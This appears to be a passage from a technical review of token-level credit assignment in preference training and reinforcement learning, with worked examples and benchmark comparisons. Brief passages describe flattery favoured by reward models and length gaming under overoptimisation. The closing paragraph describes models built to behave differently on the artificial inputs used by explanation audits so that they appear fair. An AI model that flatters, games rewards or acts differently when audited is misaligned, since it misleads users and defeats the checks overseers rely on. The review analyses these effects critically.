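A token with a probability of 0.6 under the first prompt and 0.2 under the second gets a reward of 0.25. An extra loss term then raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, in both responses. Zhou and colleagues scale this term by the pair's DPO weight. Adding its gradient to DPO's gives a push proportional to $1+\alpha\tilde r_t$ on each token in the preferred response and $-(1-\alpha\tilde r_t)$ on each token in the rejected one. These are TGDPO's weights with rewards from another source. The correction is mild, because rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and they tried α only up to 0.5, which keeps these factors between 0.75 and 1.25 in size.

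### Training only on unlikely tokens

ConfPO uses weights of 0 and 1. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, start from SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens and has no reference policy. They keep a token only if its probability is at or below the average for its response:

$$s_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\le\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

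The score is then the average over the tokens that remain, and the loss asks the preferred response to lead by a margin γ:

$$r(y)=\frac{\beta}{\sum_t s_t}\sum_t s_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)-\gamma\big).$$

In the constructed example with four responses, the parts F, A and L of "F, right" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. ConfPO trains on F and A because they fall below the average of 0.67, and it skips L. If the policy opens with F nine times out of ten, the average rises to 0.8 and ConfPO skips F too. The selection does not depend on which response was preferred.

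ConfPO kept about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% at the end. To test whether the choice of tokens matters, Yoon and colleagues trained another version on the same share of tokens, picked at random. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Tokens used | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All (SimPO) | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| Random selection | 23.3 | 24.0 |
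| Low-probability tokens (ConfPO) | 28.9 | 28.3 |

The control shows that training on fewer tokens isn't enough by itself, but not that the selected tokens account for the preference. High-probability tokens have small gradients, so skipping them removes little of the update, whereas a random selection also discards more than half of the tokens that produce most of it. The gains over SimPO are also about one standard deviation of the win rates, or roughly 1.5 points. The gains were larger when Yoon and colleagues applied the rule to DPO, with win rates rising from 18.1 to 23.3 on Mistral and from 25.4 to 29.4 on Llama.

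### Weights that follow the implicit reward

Se-DPO comes from a statistical argument. Zhao and colleagues treat each implicit token reward as a noisy measurement, $\hat r_t=r^*_t+\varepsilon_t$, where $r^*_t$ is the true token reward and the error has variance $\sigma_t^2$. If the errors are independent, the variance of the weighted total is $\sum_t c_t^2\sigma_t^2$. Setting every weight to zero would minimise it trivially, so they hold the amount of signal fixed at $\sum_t c_t|r^*_t|=C$. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the minimum satisfies

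$$2c_t\sigma_t^2-\lambda|r^*_t|=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c_t=\frac{\lambda|r^*_t|}{2\sigma_t^2}\;\propto\;\frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

If one token has a true reward of 2 and a variance of 4, and another has a reward of 1 and a variance of 1, the second should get twice the weight of the first, because its reward is half as large but its variance is only a quarter as large. Weights of 0.75 and 1.5 keep the signal at 3, the same as weights of 1 each, and cut the variance from 5 to 4.5.

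The weights reduce noise, but because the constraint uses an absolute value, they can also change the quantity being measured. Suppose one token in a response is worth +3 and four others are worth −1 each, all with the same variance. Their unweighted sum is −1, but weighting each token by its magnitude gives 9 − 4 = +5, so a slightly bad response looks good.

The true rewards are unknown, and whole-response judgments cannot determine them. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the measured magnitude $|\hat r_t|$ in place of $|r^*_t|$, which assumes that the policy has already learned roughly which tokens matter. This substitution can amplify errors. If the reward model wrongly favours F, training raises F's implicit reward and therefore its weight, which makes the implicit reward rise faster.

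They use the reference policy's entropy at each position for the variance. To check this choice, they measured how much implicit rewards fluctuated between checkpoints in the second half of a DPO run, and found a rank correlation of 0.86 with entropy. But a token that DPO consistently overvalues would count as reliable on this measure, because a persistent error doesn't fluctuate.

In practice, the formula mainly determines which information the method uses. Se-DPO runs plain DPO for about the first 4% of training. It then uses a network with 16 hidden units to compute each token's weight from $|\hat r_t|$ and the entropy, and rescales the weights to average 1 within each response. It trains this network on the same preference loss as the policy. A fixed ratio of the two inputs did not consistently beat using either one alone.

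### Results on one model

Researchers have tried four of these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each case, the model wrote several responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model, either PairRM or ArmoRM, labeled them. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult queries and, like AlpacaEval 2, uses a language model as the judge. The win rates below are not adjusted for length.

| Method and baseline | Labels | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
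|---|---|---|---|
| TGDPO against DPO | PairRM | 43.9 against 41.7 | 34.3 against 30.4 |
| TGDPO against DPO | ArmoRM | 42.5 against 40.8 | 40.5 against 36.2 |
| T-REG against DPO | ArmoRM | 51.1 against 46.0 | 40.3 against 35.9 |
| ConfPO against SimPO | PairRM | 45.0 against 44.4 | 32.8 against 32.6 |
| Se-DPO against DPO | PairRM | 47.2 against 41.7 | 42.6 against 30.4 |
| Se-DPO against DPO | ArmoRM | 50.6 against 40.8 | 43.3 against 36.2 |

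Only comparisons within a row mean much. Before any preference training, the same Llama model scored 25.3 on AlpacaEval 2 in the T-REG paper, 30.6 in the TGDPO and Se-DPO papers, and 32.2 in the ConfPO paper. Scores for plain DPO with ArmoRM labels differ by five points between papers, as much as most of the methods gain.

The T-REG result depends on scaling the extra term by the pair's weight, as well as on the token rewards. When Zhou and colleagues removed this scaling, the Arena-Hard score fell to 35.1, slightly below DPO's. On Gemma-2-9B, T-REG raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 68.9 to 70.3, but the unadjusted score fell from 66.9 to 66.4.

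Se-DPO has the largest gains and the clearest losses. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades each answer out of 10, it scored 7.4 against DPO's 8.0 with PairRM labels, and 6.9 against 8.2 with ArmoRM labels. Both Se-DPO scores are below the model's 7.9 before preference training. On the same benchmark, Se-DPO's win rate against GPT-4 was higher than DPO's with PairRM labels (41.9% against 37.5%) but lower with ArmoRM labels (40.0% against 46.3%). Its grades with PairRM labels were 9.6 for writing but only 3.9 for mathematics, 4.5 for reasoning and 4.6 for coding. Zhao and colleagues don't break down DPO's grades by skill, so it isn't clear how far the weaker skills declined.

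Longer answers explain only part of the gains. With ArmoRM labels, Se-DPO's AlpacaEval 2 answers were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but its length-adjusted win rate was still higher, at 47.4% against 38.2%. The gains also depend a lot on when training switches from plain DPO to weighted tokens. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Se-DPO scored 28.8 on Arena-Hard when the weighting started after 4% of training. It scored 22.1 when the weighting started immediately and 22.8 when it started after 20%, both below DPO's 23.2.

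A version of Se-DPO with frozen weights gained little over DPO, so Zhao and colleagues argue that weights have to keep changing during training. But that version froze its weights after the first 4% of training, when implicit rewards are still mostly noise. TGDPO also uses frozen weights, but takes them from a finished DPO model, and it did better than the frozen version of Se-DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four set-ups.

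### Penalties that hurt the preferred response

GAW-PO reweights only the tokens of the rejected response. It starts from the product $g_w\cdot g_l$ in the earlier account of why preferred responses lose probability. This product is a sum over the rejected tokens, and each token contributes $g_t\cdot g_w$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability. If the contribution is positive, penalising the token also makes the preferred response less likely. GAW-PO estimates this contribution for every rejected token.

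The method first computes a direction $g^+$ for the preferred response by adding up its tokens' gradients. It divides each gradient by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so that a few surprising tokens don't dominate. It also averages these directions over the whole dataset, which protects behaviour that preferred responses generally share. Each rejected token gets the larger of its two dot products, and a sigmoid turns that into a weight:

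$$s_t=\max\big(g_t\cdot g^+_{\text{pair}},\;g_t\cdot g^+_{\text{global}}\big),\qquad w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right).$$

Since the fraction lies between −1 and 1, the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so even the most objectionable token gets a smaller penalty than in DPO. Preferred tokens keep a weight of 1, so a shared opening now gets a net upward push, whereas DPO would give it none.

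Computing the weights for about 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, although the developer can reuse the weights. In some examples, the weights look sensible. One prompt asked for a JSON array and nothing else, and the rejected answer began with the marker for a code block. That marker got a high weight, but it got a low weight in a reply to another prompt that did not forbid it.

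With β = 0.1, the OLMo 3 model averaged 41.99 after GAW-PO and 41.02 after DPO. GAW-PO's largest gain over DPO was on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (49.8 against 45.5), but it did worse on the science test GPQA (29.8 against 33.3). However, its learning rate was five times as high as DPO's. When Dutulescu and colleagues compared the methods at the same learning rate, the two behaved similarly at the larger values of β, so the learning rate may account for much of the one-point lead.

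### Preferences at every step

The other methods start from a judgment of two whole responses and adjust the credit. Nguyen and colleagues assume a preference at every step from the outset. Their method, TBPO, compares the $t$-th token of the preferred response with the $t$-th token of the rejected one:

$$P(y^w_t\succ y^l_t)=\sigma\big(S(s^w_t,y^w_t)-S(s^l_t,y^l_t)\big).$$

The score $S$ is either the action value or the advantage under the reference policy. Once the two responses diverge, their tokens at the same position follow different texts, so a correction term accounts for one text already being better than the other. The loss averages over positions up to the length of the shorter response, so it does not train on later tokens in the longer one.

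No judge made these token-by-token comparisons. Adding one word at the start of a response would pair every later token with a different token in the other response, although a judge would hardly notice the change. The model also defines the probability that one response beats the other as the product of the probabilities that each of its tokens beats its partner. If two responses share their first ten tokens, each shared token contributes a factor of ½, so each response has less than one chance in a thousand of beating the other, but the two probabilities should add up to one.

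TBPO did well even though its account of how people judge is implausible. Llama 3 8B averaged 70.5 on six tests of knowledge and reasoning when trained with the better of TBPO's two versions, and 66.2 when trained with DPO. For Mistral 7B, the averages were 61.0 and 59.3. On 200 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, two language-model judges rated TBPO highest, although its answers were shorter than those of the other methods.

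### Did credit reach the right tokens?

An experiment with TGDPO suggests that benchmark scores are not very sensitive to the quality of the token rewards. Zhu and colleagues took rewards from two DPO models, one much worse than the other (34.8 against 41.7 on AlpacaEval 2). On the same benchmark, TGDPO scored 42.8 with the worse model's rewards and 43.9 with the better model's. On Arena-Hard, it scored 34.3 with both. Either the worse model located important tokens just as well as the better one, or the exact location of the credit made little difference.

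The methods also differ in which tokens they credit. Se-DPO reduces the weight of tokens where the reference policy is uncertain. ConfPO trains only on tokens to which the policy assigns relatively low probability, and these tend to occur where the reference policy is uncertain. Both papers report better scores than their baselines, so better scores don't show which rule identifies the tokens that matter.

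Human judgment is largely missing from this evidence. In the runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a reward model chose the preferred response and a language model judged the result. If both models favor a trait more than people do, giving that trait more credit raises the score. Flattery is a plausible example, since the general-purpose models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues picked flattering answers far more often than people did. Extra weight on F could therefore look like progress on AlpacaEval 2. Dutulescu and Nguyen avoided this problem by using tests with checkable answers, but those tests measure ability, and a model can get better at mathematics without learning what a judge liked about an answer.

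A more direct test would be to plant mistakes in good responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did with the job offer, and count how often a method assigns the most blame to the mistake. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no benchmark for token rewards, and offered three examples instead. In one, DPO gave a wrong answer a positive reward and T-REG gave it a negative one.

### Overoptimisation

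Overoptimisation means pushing a policy so far towards a measured reward that its real quality starts to fall. Yoon and colleagues argue that ConfPO reduces it by not using the KL budget on unimportant tokens. They trained models with various settings and plotted alignment with human preferences against the squared KL divergence. ConfPO's curve lies above SimPO's for both Mistral and Llama.

A higher curve means better results at the same distance from the starting model. ConfPO could be better at every distance without reducing overoptimisation, which concerns the decline after the peak. The paper also relies on benchmarks with language-model judges to measure human alignment. On Llama, ConfPO's unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 7 points higher than SimPO's, but its answers were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length reduced the lead to 1.3 points. Longer answers that score well with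 an automatic judge are a familiar result of overoptimisation. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the effect needs further investigation.

When Zhu and colleagues trained models until the loss stopped falling, DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 41.7 with its usual settings to 30.7, and SimPO's from 39.8 to 4.6, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9. This makes TGDPO easier to use, since the developer doesn't have to work out when to stop training. But runs that have converged on different losses may be at very different distances from the reference policy, so the comparison doesn't show which method degrades less at the same distance.

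The best-controlled evidence comes from GAW-PO at β = 0.002, where plain DPO collapsed. Dutulescu and colleagues compared their weights to two alternatives with nearly the same average.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 |

Roughly halving every penalty prevented the collapse, and so did weakening penalties at random. Choosing the tokens by their gradients scored about 2 points higher than the uniform version, and nearly four fifths of that gain came from the three coding tests. Most of the protection in this experiment therefore came from penalising rejected responses less, regardless of which tokens were penalised.

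## How can a reward model's score be split by simple rules?

The simplest way to split a score is to give every token an equal share. Other rules weight tokens by the reward model's attention, use the change in score as the response grows, or take token rewards from a model trained with DPO. These rules give very different shares, but the differences affect training less than one might expect, because PPO updates each token's probability using all the rewards from that token onward.

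Here is the full tomato response under each rule. The attention weights (0.2, 0.5 and 0.3) are invented, and the last row uses the implicit rewards worked out earlier for β = 1.

| Rule | F | A | L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5 |
| Attention | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Change in score as each part arrives | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| DPO implicit rewards | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.05 |

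The DPO rewards add up to only 1.05 because they measure how far the score exceeds the starting value of 3.95.

### Equal shares and attention

A reward model usually computes its score at the last token, where attention combines information from all the tokens, giving token $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses these weights to divide the score $R$ among the tokens. Its method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), averages the weights over the attention heads of the last layer, rescales them to add up to 1 over the response, and gives each token a reward of $\alpha_t R$. This adds almost no computation, since the reward model computes the weights anyway.

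Attention weights can't be negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. Suppose an insult lowers a response's score from 5 to 2. If the insult draws 60% of the attention, it still gets a reward of +1.2. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which splits scores by Shapley value instead, adds that the last layer's attention misses much of the processing in earlier layers.

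ABC leaves the best policy unchanged because it changes every response's total reward by the same constant factor. Chan and colleagues attribute this to potential-based shaping, with the final score times the attention on the tokens so far as the potential. But both factors depend on how the response ends, and a potential may depend only on the text so far. Under ABC and equal shares, a token can also affect the rewards given to earlier tokens. PPO assumes it can't, and so credits each token only with the rewards from that token onward.

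The problem is clearest when each token gets an equal share of the score. Suppose the policy has written one token and can finish with either one more or nine more. If both responses would score 5, the tokens still to be written earn 2.5 in the short response and 4.5 in the long one, so PPO would push the policy towards the long one. If the scores were negative, it would favour the short one. ABC similarly pulls the policy towards endings that attract attention.

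In practice, both rules often helped. Chan and colleagues compared them with ordinary PPO on three tasks and measured the average reward during training.

| Task and model | PPO | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Reddit summaries, GPT-J 6B | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, ABC reached PPO's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the differences were within the margin of error. On dialogue, splitting the score equally among tokens achieved most of ABC's gain without using any information about which tokens mattered. A language-model judge preferred the ABC dialogue model to the PPO model 69% of the time, but that comparison did not include the equal split.

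Spreading the reward helped most with long responses. When the researchers required film reviews of 140 to 160 tokens, ordinary PPO often reached a good policy and then deteriorated, while equal shares and ABC both stayed stable. The researchers had not searched extensively for settings that might have kept PPO stable.

ABC also greatly reduced the critic's error. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign of better value estimates, but spreading the reward also makes the critic's task easier. If every token gets an equal share of the score, only half the score is still to come halfway through the response. Even a critic that predicts only the average remaining reward at each position would have about a third of the mean squared error it would have if the whole score came at the end.

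### Scoring the response as it grows

RED, short for reward redistribution, gives each token the change in score that comes with it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, define the reward for token $t$ as

$$\tilde r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to and including that token, and $y_{<t}$ is the response before it. The reward model already computes an internal state at every position, so RED applies the model's existing output layer to each of them. (Zhang's survey describes RED as training a separate linear probe, but the method needs no extra training.)

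The shares depend on the order of the parts. In the order F, A, L, the score goes from 0 to 1, 3 and 5, so the parts get 1, 2 and 2. If the explanation (L) came before the answer (A) and the response still scored 5, F would get 1, L would get 0 and A would get 4. Together, A and L earn 2 points that neither earns alone, and RED gives those points to whichever comes second. F gets 1 point wherever it appears.

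The idea comes from an older method, RUDDER, which Zhang describes as training a model to predict the final result from a partial sequence. An ordinary reward model isn't trained to do this. Rashid and colleagues showed that whole-response judgments leave its scores for partial text arbitrary, which is a reason to expect the method to fail.

### Prefix scores as a baseline

To see why it doesn't, add up the rewards from token $t$ to the end. Without discounting, nearly everything cancels:

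$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\tilde r_k=\big[R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{<t})\big]+\big[R(x,y_{\le t+1})-R(x,y_{\le t})\big]+\dots=R(x,y)-R(x,y_{<t}).$$

Each token gets the full response's score minus the score of the text before the token. That text was already there when the policy chose the token, so its score is a REINFORCE baseline, and subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove this in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* for any baseline that depends only on what came before the choice.

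The result holds even if the prefix scores are meaningless. If the reward model gave F alone a score of −40, any answer after F would get 40 extra points, whether right or wrong. The effects of those extra points on the updates would cancel on average, but they would make the updates very noisy.

How much noise a baseline removes depends on how well it predicts the final score. The table uses the earlier policy, which opens with F half the time, answers correctly half the time and always adds L. It shows how far one sampled response pushes the right answer's logit, depending on what we subtract from the score.

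| Subtracted from the score | F, right | F, wrong | Plain, right | Plain, wrong | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.27 |
| Score of the text so far (RED) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average score | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| True value of the text so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

RED removes the noise from the opener's score so far, but its baseline doesn't include the likely score from the rest of the response. Subtracting the average score works much better in this example. The average push towards F is also the same in every row, so RED doesn't correct the point that the reward model mistakenly gives for flattery.

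### When the value function is wrong

PPO also subtracts a critic's estimate. With RED's rewards, the critic has to predict how much higher the final score will be than the score so far. Call this estimate $\hat U$. The change that PPO calculates at each token is then

$$\delta_t=\big[R(x,y_{\le t})+\hat U(s_{t+1})\big]-\big[R(x,y_{<t})+\hat U(s_t)\big].$$

This is the ordinary formula with $R+\hat U$ in place of the usual value estimate. If the critic is exactly right, $R+\hat U$ equals the true value, so RED makes no difference at any λ. When λ is below 1, any errors in the critic bias the update differently with RED than without it.

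With an untrained critic that always predicts zero, ordinary PPO at λ = 0 gives L all 5 points and F and A none, while RED gives F 1 point and A and L 2 points each. At λ = 0.95, which Li and colleagues used, ordinary PPO with this critic would pass almost none of the final score back to the early tokens of a long response. RED gives those tokens a signal straight away, but the signal can be misleading. If L comes before A, RED at λ = 0 gives L nothing, even though L makes the answer worth 2 points more.

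A better starting point for the critic would provide some of the same benefit. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes initialising the critic from the reward model as standard practice. Ordinary PPO then begins with value estimates close to the prefix scores. If a developer initialised the critic this way with RED, the prefix scores would count twice until the critic learned to correct for it.

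RLOO has no critic and uses only each response's total reward. RED's rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so it cancels out when RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses. RED should therefore have no effect on RLOO unless the developer also changes RLOO.

Li and colleagues nevertheless report results for RLOO combined with token rewards, without explaining how RLOO uses those rewards. On question answering with LLaMA-7B, the combination scored 0.25 on test prompts, compared with −0.08 for plain RLOO. On training prompts, the combination scored only 0.30, compared with 1.26 for plain RLOO. Either the combination used a different update rule or the results vary a lot between runs. One natural change to the rule would be to weight each token by the rewards from that token onward,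 which would not change the expected gradient.

### RED's results

Li and colleagues tested RED with PPO on question answering and on summaries of Reddit posts. The question-answering data came from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt. The table gives average reward-model scores on test prompts. These scores are comparable only within a row. Li and colleagues did not report ABC for Qwen2.5.

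| Task and base model | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| Questions, Llama 3 8B | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 | – | 4.50 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Summaries, Llama 3 8B | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.623 | – | 1.668 |

ABC's earlier gains did not carry over to these models and tasks, where it fell below plain PPO in every comparison. On questions with Llama 3, it ended slightly below the model's score of 2.51 before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights fail to capture what the reward model responds to. The pull towards attention-grabbing endings could also have contributed.

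RED scored highest throughout, but GPT-4's judgments were less clear. On questions with LLaMA-7B, RED beat the starting model 59.5% of the time and lost 20.5%, while PPO won 33.5% and lost 31.5%. With Llama 3, the margin of wins over losses was 13 points for RED and 12.5 for PPO. With Qwen2.5, PPO had the larger margin, 6.5 points to RED's 5. When GPT-4 compared the two Llama 3 models directly, it chose RED's answers 41% of the time and PPO's 29%. Twenty human participants, who saw ten questions each, chose RED's answers 42% of the time and PPO's 23.5%.

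Other findings in the paper make it hard to attribute these gains to better credit assignment. The RED model moved further from the reference policy than the PPO model did, so some of the extra reward may come from larger updates. In another run, the researchers added back the prompt's score, spread evenly over the tokens. This barely changed the result on training prompts (3.34 instead of 3.35), but the test score dropped from 3.48 to 2.77. If the test score can move by 0.71 when the training result barely changes, the gain of 0.35 on Qwen2.5 isn't very informative.

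Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total fixed. The noise was about as large as the rewards' own spread, yet RED still beat ordinary PPO. They present this as evidence that even a poor split can work, which fits the derivation above, since noise that averages to zero acts like a random baseline. The experiment doesn't test errors that consistently favour the same tokens. In a separate survey, people judged 97% of the token rewards they saw to be reasonable, but they had no alternative split to compare them with.

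### Token rewards from a DPO model

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) uses two sources of reward. Zhong and colleagues first train a model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ with DPO. They then run PPO from the original model and give each token the reward

$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

with an ordinary reward model's score added at the last token and the usual KL penalty throughout. They set $\beta_1$ to 0.05.

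Rafailov and colleagues showed that if the DPO model were the best policy for the scores, the running total of these rewards would be proportional to $V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_0)$, the change in value since the start of the response. The total would therefore predict how well the text could turn out, which a reward model's score for an unfinished response isn't guaranteed to do. But that prediction would be for the best policy, and PPO needs values for the current one.

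Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for token rewards. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens and responses of 5 tokens, a learner that sees only whole-response scores may have to try all 100,000 responses to find the best one. If each token's reward is its log-probability under an ideal policy, and that policy gives some response a probability of at least 1 in 10, about 100 tries are enough, because the learner can rule out every response with a bad beginning. The argument assumes that correct token rewards are available, but a DPO model has to infer them from the same whole-response preferences that a reward model is trained on.

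The experiments used Llama 3 8B and the UltraFeedback preferences. To test whether the reward's placement mattered, Zhong and colleagues moved the same token rewards to the ends of sentences or to the end of the response. They also tried subtracting the DPO rewards' sum at the last token, so that only the reward model's score remained in the total. Both benchmarks below adjust for length or style.

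| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO, rewards at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, rewards at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, all rewards at the end | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO, DPO total subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The comparison with ordinary PPO is confounded because PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters and RTO used one with 1 billion, and the learning rates also differed. The three versions of RTO that only move the rewards are much more informative, because a given response gets the same total reward under each. Placing the rewards at every token instead of at the end raised the scores by about 6 and 7 points. Subtracting the DPO total made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from the timing of the rewards.

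These runs used λ = 0.95 and allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens, so a reward at the end would reach early tokens only through the critic. If the critic had been accurate, the timing of rewards would not have mattered. The gain is good evidence that earlier rewards help PPO under those conditions, but weaker evidence that the DPO model had found the right tokens, because Zhong and colleagues did not try spreading the same total equally across tokens. That rule had already produced most of ABC's gain on dialogue.

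## How does the Shapley value split a score?

The Shapley value credits each part of a response with the average change in score from adding it, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. RED uses only the order in which the model wrote them.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for *cooperative games*, in which players earn a payoff together and must divide it. A game consists of a set of players and a function $v$ that gives the payoff for every *coalition* (subset of players). In SCAR, Cao and colleagues treat the parts of a response as the players, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for a response that contains only the parts in $S$.

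### Six orders of three parts

The eight scores for the constructed tomato response already define a game. Here is what each part adds in each order:

| Order | F | A | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, A, L | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| F, L, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A, F, L | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A, L, F | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| L, F, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| L, A, F | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1** | **3** | **1** |

The answer A and the explanation L earn 2 points only when both are present. In every order, those points go to whichever of the two comes later. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets 1 of those points on average.

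Different orders often lead to the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them by coalition. For a set $N$ of $n$ players, player $i$ gets

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the players in $S$, and no others, come before $i$. For A, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for F alone and L alone, and 1/3 for F and L together. The formula gives 2/3 + 2/6 + 4/6 + 4/3 = 3, as in the table.

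### Four conditions and one rule

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these four conditions in every game:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the payoff of the full group minus that of the empty coalition.
- *Symmetry*: two players get equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- *Null player*: a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
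- *Linearity*: if the payoffs in one game are the sum of the payoffs in two others, its shares are the sum of theirs.

The tomato response shows why no other rule works. Its scores are the sum of the scores from three simpler games. The first gives 1 point if F is present, the second gives 2 if A is present, and the third gives 2 if A and L are both present. In the first two, every other player is null, so F gets 1 and A gets 2. In the third, F is null and the other two are interchangeable, so A and L get 1 each. By linearity, the totals are 1 for F, 3 for A and 1 for L. Any game can be split this way, with negative points where players reduce each other's contributions.

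If we drop a condition, other rules are possible. RED's shares of 1, 2 and 2 come from a single fixed order and meet every condition except symmetry. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that gives null players nothing and every other player an equal share. This rule fails only linearity, and it would give each part of the tomato response 5/3.

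Some game theorists consider linearity the most questionable of the Shapley value's conditions, because the sum of two games often has no clear meaning. The sum is sometimes meaningful for reward models, as when developers add one model's score for helpfulness to another's for harmlessness. Linearity then ensures that splitting the total gives each token the same share as splitting the two scores separately and adding the results.

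The uniqueness result applies once someone has chosen the players and how to score each coalition, including the empty response. SCAR scores the empty response 0, but preference data determine a reward model's scores for a prompt only up to an added constant. If every other score rises by 3, the predicted preferences stay the same, but whichever part comes first gets 3 extra points. Each of the three parts comes first in a third of the orders, so every share rises by 1.

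### What replaces a missing part

To calculate $v(S)$, a program has to fill the gaps left by the missing parts or close them. SCAR fills them with blank spaces. Cao and colleagues say that ideally the policy would write new text for the gaps, and $v(S)$ would be the average score of the resulting responses. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) deletes the missing parts and joins the rest.

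These choices can produce very different shares, especially with negation. Suppose someone asks what a tomato is, botanically, and the response is "It is not a vegetable." Treat "not" and "a vegetable" as the players and leave "It is" in place. These constructed scores show what might happen:

| Parts kept | Deletion | Blanks | Sampling from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
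| "not" | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "a vegetable" | −4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Share of "not"** | **3** | **1** | **1.5** |
| **Share of "a vegetable"** | **−1** | **1** | **0** |

Deleting "not" leaves a fluent but false sentence, which scores −4. Replacing "not" with a blank gives a score of 0, because the reward model in this example treats the sentence as unfinished. For the last column, suppose the policy writes "not" after "It is" three quarters of the time, writes "really" otherwise, and always ends with "a vegetable". The average score is then 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5.

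"A vegetable" gets a negative, positive or zero share depending on what replaces it, even though the response and its score stay the same. Sampling replacements from the policy has the clearest meaning for training, since it compares each part with what the policy would otherwise have written. It also takes the most compute, because each coalition needs several samples.

If parts of a response are deleted or replaced with blanks, the reward model has to score fragments. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Nath and colleagues argue that standard preference reward models can't score fragments properly. Nath and colleagues get their own scores from a product search engine, where a query with a phrase missing is still a valid query. In one example, adding "coats" to two earlier phrases raised the score from 0.50 to 0.72.

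A policy generates text from left to right, so a sampled replacement that fits the text before the gap may clash with the text after it. Researchers who study predictions from tabular data have two main solutions to the same problem. *Interventional* methods sample replacements without regard to the parts they keep, while *conditional* methods sample only replacements that fit those parts.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Interventional methods test a model on inputs unlike any in its training data, so its output may mean little. Other researchers exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the Shapley values made them look fair.

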